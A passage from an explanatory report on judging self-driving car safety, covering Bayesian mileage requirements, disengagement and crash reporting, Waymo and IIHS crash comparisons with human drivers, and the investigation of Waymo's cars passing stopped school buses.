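Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the car's rate is below b. For a clean record, this worst prior puts all of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above b, because an unsafe car is most likely to have a clean record if it is only barely unsafe. After n clean miles, the odds that the rate is below b are then

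θ/(1 − θ) × e^((b − g)n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If b is the human rate and θ is 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles of driving. If θ is 0.1 instead, they start at 1 to 9 and have to increase 171 times, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

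Evidence of understanding enters the statistics through θ. Zhao and colleagues favour the example of a simple safety monitor that can bring the car to a safe stop. Such a monitor need not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The starting value of θ would come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, as the fraction of them that later proved free of safety faults.

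Interpretability findings would need the same kind of track record. If researchers traced how a driving model recognises school buses, an assessor would still have to judge how often models with such a mechanism have very low death rates overall. Misjudging a school bus is only one of many ways a car can kill someone, so this finding alone should raise θ very little.

The formula also shows how much the result depends on θ. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road miles at all, so a manufacturer has an incentive to argue for a high θ. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, warn that even thorough assessments before operation can be badly wrong, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. The method does prevent one kind of overclaiming, because it gives no confidence in any limit stricter than g, however long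 the clean record. The assessor's stated beliefs provide no basis for such confidence.

With θ at 0.9, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 69 million miles if they include no deaths and about 1.6 billion if they include one. The stated beliefs allow a car that meets the goal to have a death rate as low as the floor, where a death would be almost impossible. In the worst case, a death is therefore overwhelming evidence that the car does not meet the goal. Much of the increase comes from the very low floor. An assessor who could justify a floor of one death per 100 billion miles would need about 710 million miles with one death. Strong prior evidence thus reduces the miles required when there are no deaths, but makes the first death more damaging to the claim.

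### What the average conceals

So far the calculations have treated a car's rate of harm as a single number rather than as R, the sum of shares times rates.

Suppose that an automated system causes 0.2 harms per million miles in ordinary driving, and 20 per million in a rare scene that makes up 0.1% of its miles. Human drivers cause 1.0 per million in both. The system's overall rate is

R = 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.22

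The system looks 78% safer than people, although it is 20 times as dangerous as they are in the rare scene. Elsewhere it is one-fifth as dangerous, so if the scene's share of miles is s, the system's overall advantage disappears when 0.2(1 − s) + 20s = 1, which gives s = 0.8/19.8, or about 4%.

| Share of miles in the rare scene | System's harms per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
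| 0.1% | 0.22 | 78% fewer |
| 1% | 0.40 | 60% fewer |
| 4% | 0.99 | 1% fewer |
| 10% | 2.18 | 118% more |

A company could reach the lower rows without changing its software, for example by taking a contract to drive children to and from school.

A large record may not reveal the problem. Over 50 million miles, the system would cause about 11 harms where people would cause 50, and few analysts would doubt that it was safer. But it would spend only 50,000 of those miles in the rare scene, where it would cause one harm on average and would have a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of causing none. Even a system that handled the scene perfectly would need 3 million harm-free miles there, and therefore 3 billion miles of normal service, to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse there than people.

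Koopman (2023) gives the extreme hypothetical of a clearly fixable defect that puts schoolchildren at ten times the present risk. Such a defect could go undetected for a long time while the record stayed good.

### Testing scene by scene

Developers can stage the rare scene on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, examine when this works better than accumulating miles. They write the total risk as the same sum of shares times rates, where the shares make up the operational profile, or how often each type of situation occurs in use.

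Neither staged tests nor ordinary driving is always better at finding faults. Suppose a car has one fault, which shows up in only one type of scenario, and testers divide their tests equally among N types. If both methods are equally likely to trigger the fault once they reach that type, staged tests do better when the type makes up less than 1/N of ordinary driving. With 100 types, a type that makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving gets 1% of the staged tests, ten times its share on the road. With 5,000 types, it gets 0.02% of the staged tests, so ordinary driving would test it more often.

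The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. Testers therefore can't tell a regulator how much risk remains just by covering every scenario on a list. They also need the failure rate for each type of scenario and the share of driving it represents. A school-bus test can still establish whether a car draws the distinction, but not how many people the car will injure.

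Testers who rely on simulation must also check whether simulated failures match real ones. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to do this. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this only to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it, when it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%).

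The check works for near misses because they are fairly common. But 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain no deaths, so a simulator that could never produce a fatal crash would match their death count perfectly. Similar totals can also come from different failures, so a simulator might pass while missing the hazard the testers care about.

### Records that omit the type of failure

A record can also be misleading because of what people chose to log. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or blocks each manoeuvre a car's software proposes. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous one (a miss). Some logs distinguish the two, while others record only that the monitor failed.

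Omitting the type of failure from the log makes no difference while the record is clean, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. Suppose the assessor believes only that the monitor's combined failure rate cannot be zero. A good monitor might then never raise a false alarm. If so, a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not a good one, and in the worst case no number of later successes can restore confidence. An assessor whose log omits the type of failure would calculate that a finite number is enough, which is too optimistic even though the calculation looks cautious.

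The infinite requirement depends on believing that a monitor is incapable of false alarms, which few engineers would believe. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each type of failure, the requirement becomes finite, but it can still be about 1,000 times larger than the figure from the less detailed log. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failures and using the lowest.

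Companies should record essential distinctions in their data. For example, a company that logs traffic violations should record whether each one involved a school bus, because nobody can reliably recover that information from the total.

### Which assumption fails under each form of shift

All of these calculations rest on assumptions about how future driving will resemble past driving. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases, add doubt about these assumptions to the statistical doubt. If an assessor has 95% confidence in a car if the assumptions hold, and 90% confidence in the assumptions, the two figures together justify only about 86% confidence in the car.

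**When the mix of situations changes**, the assumption that the overall rate stays constant fails. Recomputing R with the new shares, as in the table of rare-scene shares, works only if the categories are narrow enough. For example, a rate for school-bus encounters measured mostly in daylight will not hold for a route that runs before dawn.

A related problem can arise without any move or update. Easy conditions often last for weeks, so a long clean run may owe more to the weather than to the driving. Salako and Muhammad calculate that when an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence in the system first rises as clean results accumulate, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception, using the example of nuclear reactor protection systems. If the assessor starts with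 some confidence that the system has no faults, clean tests cannot eventually undermine confidence in it. That initial belief is easier to defend for simple shutdown logic than for a neural network that drives a car.

**New situations.** The assumption that the test miles are a fair sample of future miles fails here. The rate of harm in the new situation is unknown, but an analyst can calculate how high it would have to be to cancel the system's advantage. Suppose the system in the example moves to a city where 10% of its miles are on snow, everything else stays the same, and people still cause 1.0 harms per million miles. Its advantage would disappear if it caused more than about 8 harms per million miles on snow. Winter tests, or evidence about how its perception works, could help determine whether it would.

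After an update, we can no longer assume that the old rates of harm describe the new software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest that the overall rate might still stay roughly constant, because a separate safety monitor could keep catching dangerous errors while the learning software changes. They regard this as only a first approximation, because new software makes different errors and the monitor may not catch them equally well.

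The old record is still worth something, and the 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues calculates how much. The assessor adds one more number, φ, which is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that θ is 0.9 and that the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, just enough for 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. To reach the same confidence in the new version, the assessor needs:

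- no further miles if φ is 100%
- about 19 million clean miles if φ is 99%
- about 170 million if φ is 80%

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed, because the assessor has direct evidence that the old version meets the engineering goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If φ is 10% or less, the calculation gives no confidence. The same figures apply when the car moves to a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car.

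More clean driving with the old version reduces the miles that the new one needs only up to a point, after which each additional clean mile increases them. An extremely long clean record also supports the possibility, which the assessor has not ruled out, that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not. This effect results from worst-case reasoning, but it reflects a real difficulty, since the safer the old version was, the harder it is for an update to be at least as safe.

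The argument therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify φ. The assessor could support a high φ by repeating old tests on the new version or by showing that the update left the relevant parts of the model unchanged. This evidence is needed because an update can make a system less safe, as happened with the release that made Waymo's cars set off past stopped school buses. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, develop this type of argument further for vehicles that engineers have reason to think they have improved.

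### Releasing a system in stages

When old evidence carries over poorly, a company can make a smaller claim. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini, 2021) formalizes the common practice of starting with limited operation and expanding it as safe experience accumulates. The claim at each stage covers only the next stretch of driving.

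*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest probability of further failure-free operation that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The formula needs its own worst-case prior, because the most cautious prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another.

With θ at 0.9 and the same goal as before, an assessor who has seen one million miles without a death can be at least 97% confident that the next million will also be free of deaths. After 69 million such miles, this rises to about 99.9%. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would complete a million miles without a death about 98.9% of the time. Early on, the guarantee is therefore weaker than the human record, and people sharing the road with the cars face a risk that nobody has yet shown to be lower than the risk from human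 drivers. A small fleet limits the number of people exposed. After each significant update, the count of death-free miles returns to zero unless the company can justify carrying some of it over.

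## Crash and disengagement records of self-driving cars

For years, the best-known public figures on self-driving cars were counts of how often test drivers had to take over. Crash rates are better evidence, but they became available only after a fleet had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

### Counting takeovers

A disengagement happens when a self-driving car under test hands control to a human or a human takes control from it. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, companies had to report a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, they gave the type of road, who or what had started the disengagement,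 and the cause in plain language. They also reported each car's monthly mileage.

Many people ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018 and presented this as a 50% reduction. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) gave 13,219 miles for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, a rival backed by General Motors. By then Waymo had turned against the measure, saying that it "does not provide relevant insights", according to Reuters' *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports*. Waymo's figure was good at the time, so the company was not simply excusing a bad result.

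Nobody could tell from these figures whose cars drove better, partly because companies counted disengagements differently. Safety drivers take over whenever they are in doubt, often unnecessarily. According to the blog post *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the cases where nothing bad would have happened. No other company had explained its method. The companies' descriptions of causes were also hard to compare. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020) points out that "perception discrepancy", the most common label, could cover anything from a precaution to a very dangerous malfunction.

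Companies also drove on different mixes of roads. They had to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate separate rates for highways and city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that driving mainly on highways is likely to lower the disengagement rate. For example, if a car needs help once every 20,000 highway miles and once every 2,000 city miles, a company that splits its test miles equally between the two would report about 3,600 miles per disengagement. If it moved to 90% highway driving, it would report about 10,500 with the same software.

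A company could therefore improve its figure by avoiding hard roads, and Fenwick reports that some in the industry accused competitors of doing so. It could also keep unfinished software out of California, although developers find faults in such software by testing it under supervision. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating the rate as a measure of safety encourages companies to improve the rate rather than safety. They add that a driver's ability to supervise changes as the car improves. A falling count may then mean that the software needs less help or that its supervisors have become slower to intervene.

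California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as a view of each company's own operations, not a basis for comparison. The reports left out simulation, testing in other states and, most importantly, cars in commercial service. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses them as an example of data collected for one purpose and then mistaken for a benchmark. The written descriptions were probably more useful than the totals, since a regulator could at least use them to ask a company about a particular kind of failure.

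### What California requires now

The DMV first tried to repair the count. In California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it proposed monthly reports with standard categories, and companies would have had to include takeovers that their simulations showed to be unnecessary. The rules it finally adopted on 28 April 2026 abolished disengagement reports instead. Under the current text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies report:

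- crashes, in the format that the federal government uses
- each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably
- each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves or drives it, including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle
- each time a car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more
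- the miles each car drives, every month

All of these duties except crash reporting began 120 days after the rules took effect. Since 1 July 2026, police officers can also issue a notice when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the reports on crashes, malfunctions, stalled cars and miles also cover commercial fleets, and only the braking reports are limited to testing.

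The braking reports come closest to evidence of understanding. A company must state what type of object its system perceived before it braked, such as a vehicle or a pedestrian, or that it recognized no object. A car that often brakes when nothing is in its way is failing to distinguish obstacles from clear road, even if no crash results.

Some of the old weaknesses remain. Companies still judge whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or only a precaution. They must report the coordinates of each malfunction, but not how many miles they drove on each type of road. The DMV can therefore see whether malfunctions cluster downtown, but not how much of the driving took place there.

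### How a crash comparison works

Crashes are harder than takeovers to exclude from the count by choosing a narrow definition. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars, and these reports supply the robotaxi data for comparisons with human drivers. Each adjustment Waymo makes to its human benchmark can change the result considerably.

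Comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers depend on whether the rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The average crash in US police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so the country has 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate has to be compared with the higher figure. Using the lower one would make robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

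NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so analysts divide the police count by 0.68 to correct for them. Waymo's corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for its own cars, a reduction of 82%. The national estimate may not fit the cities where Waymo operates, but without the correction the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

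Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive. If bₖ is the human crash rate in district k and wₖ the share of the fleet's miles there, the benchmark is

B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a rate of 3.1, because people would crash about that often if they drove the same mix of miles.

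Analysts cannot account for every difference between Waymo's driving and human driving. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the traffic data that Waymo uses are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day. It also cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in other research, but its public crash figures show only how the fleet compares with existing traffic.

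### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt over their 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). The benchmark predicts about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
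| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due more to a high benchmark than to unusually good driving there. San Francisco also accounts for nearly 60% of the injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided, but only 30% of the miles. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would still be about 76%. The combined benchmark for all cities would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers.

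Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected for human drivers, with about 3 crashes compared with 58. Because the count is so low, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and it sometimes publishes before obtaining the report. The human figure may also be too low, because it is not corrected for unreported crashes.

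Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has too few miles to detect a difference, as expected from the sample-size calculations for rare harms. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, instead. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but it can't be used to find deaths that only an automated car would cause.

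The results by type of crash are less even than the results by city:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
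| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those in the benchmark. Waymo's table does not show which vehicle hit the other in the front-to-rear crashes.

Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough through its safety case and related checks before each software release, and does not offer these retrospective figures as proof that they are.

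### An independent count

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for the reporting gap, the IIHS researchers removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, whereas Waymo adds an estimate of the crashes that people fail to report.

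The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a human was driving left 736. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered yes or maybe for only 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

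Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 4% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from almost 90% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

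The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's driverless cars would have appeared 83% worse than people if the researchers had counted all 372 crashes involving them, however trivial, and 88% better if they had counted only the 25 they were confident somebody would report. The researchers cautiously included every "maybe" as well. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked as reportable and 16% of those they had rejected.

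The gap between 68% and Waymo's 82% arises mainly because IIHS included crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. This agreement is reassuring but less exact than it looks, because the underlying rates differ widely. IIHS counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's page lists 0.67 and 3.77. Waymo includes any alleged injury and raises the human figure to match, whereas IIHS left out some minor injuries that people would probably not report. Both rates are about 2.5 times as high on Waymo's page, so their ratio hardly changes.

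The methods differ most in San Francisco. IIHS put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's estimate would be about 4.6. Much of the remaining difference is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because dense districts have more crashes. The IIHS approach requires less modelling, but it relies on the official estimate of miles driven in the San Francisco area. That estimate jumped by 29% in 2024, possibly because of an error, which lowered the human crash rate.

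The IIHS study also helps explain Waymo's weaker front-to-rear result. In two-vehicle crashes of this type, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human drivers, but with so few crashes this difference could be due to chance.

A self-driving car can be to blame for a crash even when it is hit from behind. Among the 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies, with or without a safety driver, the researchers judged that the automated car was or may have been the main contributor in seven, although it had struck the other vehicle in only three. A car can contribute to being hit by braking hard needlessly, for example. According to the California State Assembly paper, NHTSA investigated Cruise over rear-end collisions of this kind and closed the case after a software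 recall.

Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo's injury rate is also low partly because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so nobody inside could be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Empty cars still benefit the public, unless the extra trips add too much traffic. At Waymo's reported rate, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

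The two studies are not fully independent of each other, because both depend on crash reports that companies write about their own cars and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The IIHS study provides an outside check on the benchmark and on how crashes were sorted, but not on the raw data.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that uses liability claims, in which somebody seeks payment for damage or injury, instead of police reports. The first study, as Waymo summarizes it, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

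The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. This partly answers Koopman's objection to counting old cars in the human average, but not his objection about drunk drivers, because the people driving newer cars still include some who are drunk.

Claims are useful because they depend partly on who was at fault. If another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the collision adds to the crash count but should rarely lead to a successful claim against the robotaxi's owner. The result therefore supports the view that Waymo's cars seldom cause the crashes they are in. Since Waymo took part in the research, the result provides weaker independent confirmation than the IIHS study does.

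### Companies that do not publish their miles

All of this evidence concerns Waymo. IIHS also found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but could not calculate crash rates for them. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes, but not miles driven, to the federal government, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage, the crash counts don't show how safe the other companies' cars are.

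Crash descriptions allow only weak comparisons. The researchers thought the automated car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's reportable driverless crashes and 16% of Waymo's. These are shares of each company's crashes, so they do not show which fleet crashed more often. Waymo's good record is not evidence about a competitor with different sensors and software.

NHTSA set up its reporting system mainly to find defects, and researchers have to work around its design. Companies file several reports on the same crash, black out parts of the descriptions and use vague phrases such as "minor damage". The injury categories do not match those in police records. The database also does not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so a drop in reports after that date may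 not mean fewer crashes.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, and to record separately whether a human was supervising. They warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. California's new mileage reports could provide some of the missing mileage data for fleets in the state, although companies may ask the DMV to keep information confidential as a trade secret.

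### What a crash record leaves out

Injury rates do not include traffic violations without a collision, such as Waymo's around school buses. California's police notices will record some of these violations, but only when an officer is watching, so the number of notices will depend on where police are watching as well as on how the cars drive.

Stalled cars can also do harm without a collision. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described robotaxis that had blocked traffic for a few minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly. The authority thought the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, since many happened late at night when few people were around to notice. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and the company halved its fleet under an agreement with the DMV. During a power cut in December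 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road when traffic signals went dark. The DMV had been learning of such incidents from social media and the news.

If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient gets worse, crash records do not include that harm. In the new reports, companies must state how long each driverless car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the reports will still not include what happened to the patient.

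Waymo's comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, that crash does not count against Waymo. The same is true for human drivers, because police records do not list vehicles that made no contact. The omission would favour robotaxis only if they caused more such crashes than human drivers do, and the available data are not enough to show whether they do.

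Finally, the record covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise a car when its software has trouble with a situation. Waymo regards this help as part of the system's design, and someone deciding whether to allow the service can reasonably do the same. But a low crash rate does not show that the software alone drew the right distinctions, since a person may have drawn some of them.

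### New places, roads, weather and software

Waymo's own injury rate has stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities, which gives some reason to expect good results in new cities that resemble them. The first months in a city can establish little, however. In Austin, IIHS had only two crashes to analyze, and Waymo's rate looked no better than the human one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

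None of the five cities has much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. IIHS found that two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, but nobody has published how many miles the cars drove in the rain, so the low count could mean that they handle rain well or that they rarely drove in it.

Waymo also excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and its driverless cars did not use them at all during the IIHS study period. Yet 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS police data happened on interstates and freeways. City streets also involve little driving at similar speeds. None of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, while about a fifth of human crashes did, even with freeways excluded. Extending Waymo's results to freeways would require other evidence that its cars can handle higher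 speeds.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that separating them by version would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so quickly. These are fair reasons to use an average, but the crash rate of the version now on the road may differ from it.

Some faults in a software update would show up in the crash record much sooner than others. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week. In 4 million miles, it would have about 3 injury crashes at its past rate and about 15 at the human benchmark rate, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would probably become obvious within weeks. Crashes that cause serious injuries are much rarer, at about one per 90 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, Waymo would need several hundred million miles to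 be reasonably sure of it, and would probably have replaced the software long before then.

Outside checks are even slower. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 but covered crashes only up to December 2024. By the time it came out, Waymo had driven more than five times as many miles as it covered.

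## Investigations of driving failures

An investigation of a single event can explain why a crash happened, which a crash rate cannot do, and it can also cover a violation that hurt nobody. Investigators use video, the car's logs and the company's answers to reconstruct what the software detected, what it predicted and why the car moved. This often identifies the distinction that the system failed to make.

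### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In the recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo traces its cars' violations to a conflict between this duty and a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses:

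1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users are about to do.
3. From this prediction, it calculates that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The feature that prevents such blocking makes the car drive on, although the bus is still loading or unloading.

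The feature existed in earlier software without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions triggered the feature at stopped school buses.

So the cars had recognised the school buses and responded correctly at first, but then another rule took priority. A test of whether the software could recognise a school bus would probably have missed the fault. To find it, testers would have had to keep the bus standing, with its stop arm out, long enough to see whether the car set off again.

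The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went past it. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to students getting off. The agency opened an inquiry on 17 October. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened already, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

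Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

The rate at which Waymo's cars passed school buses with their stop arms extended helped to expose the fault, which did not show up in a broader outcome statistic, the injury rate. Waymo could calculate the narrower rate because it recorded these events separately.

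On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall the software. Waymo did not publish the human rates in the recall report or explain how much they mattered. Blad reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than people. If Waymo already believed this in December, it recalled software that it considered safer than human drivers around school buses, and so did not treat doing better than people as enough to make the behaviour acceptable. However, Waymo was also under pressure from NHTSA, whose head of defects investigations had emailed the company on 24 November to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

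### Violations after the repair

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so its record is unusually detailed. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had told the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

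Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. But the violations continued. The district had issued its 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until the problem was solved. Waymo refused. The request would have stopped service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so it was much broader than a ban limited to streets near schools.

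Waymo accepted an offer to test its cars with the district's buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot in early December and spent four hours testing them with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot lacks the other traffic that can complicate a real encounter, so even good results there would have been limited evidence of how the cars would behave on city streets.

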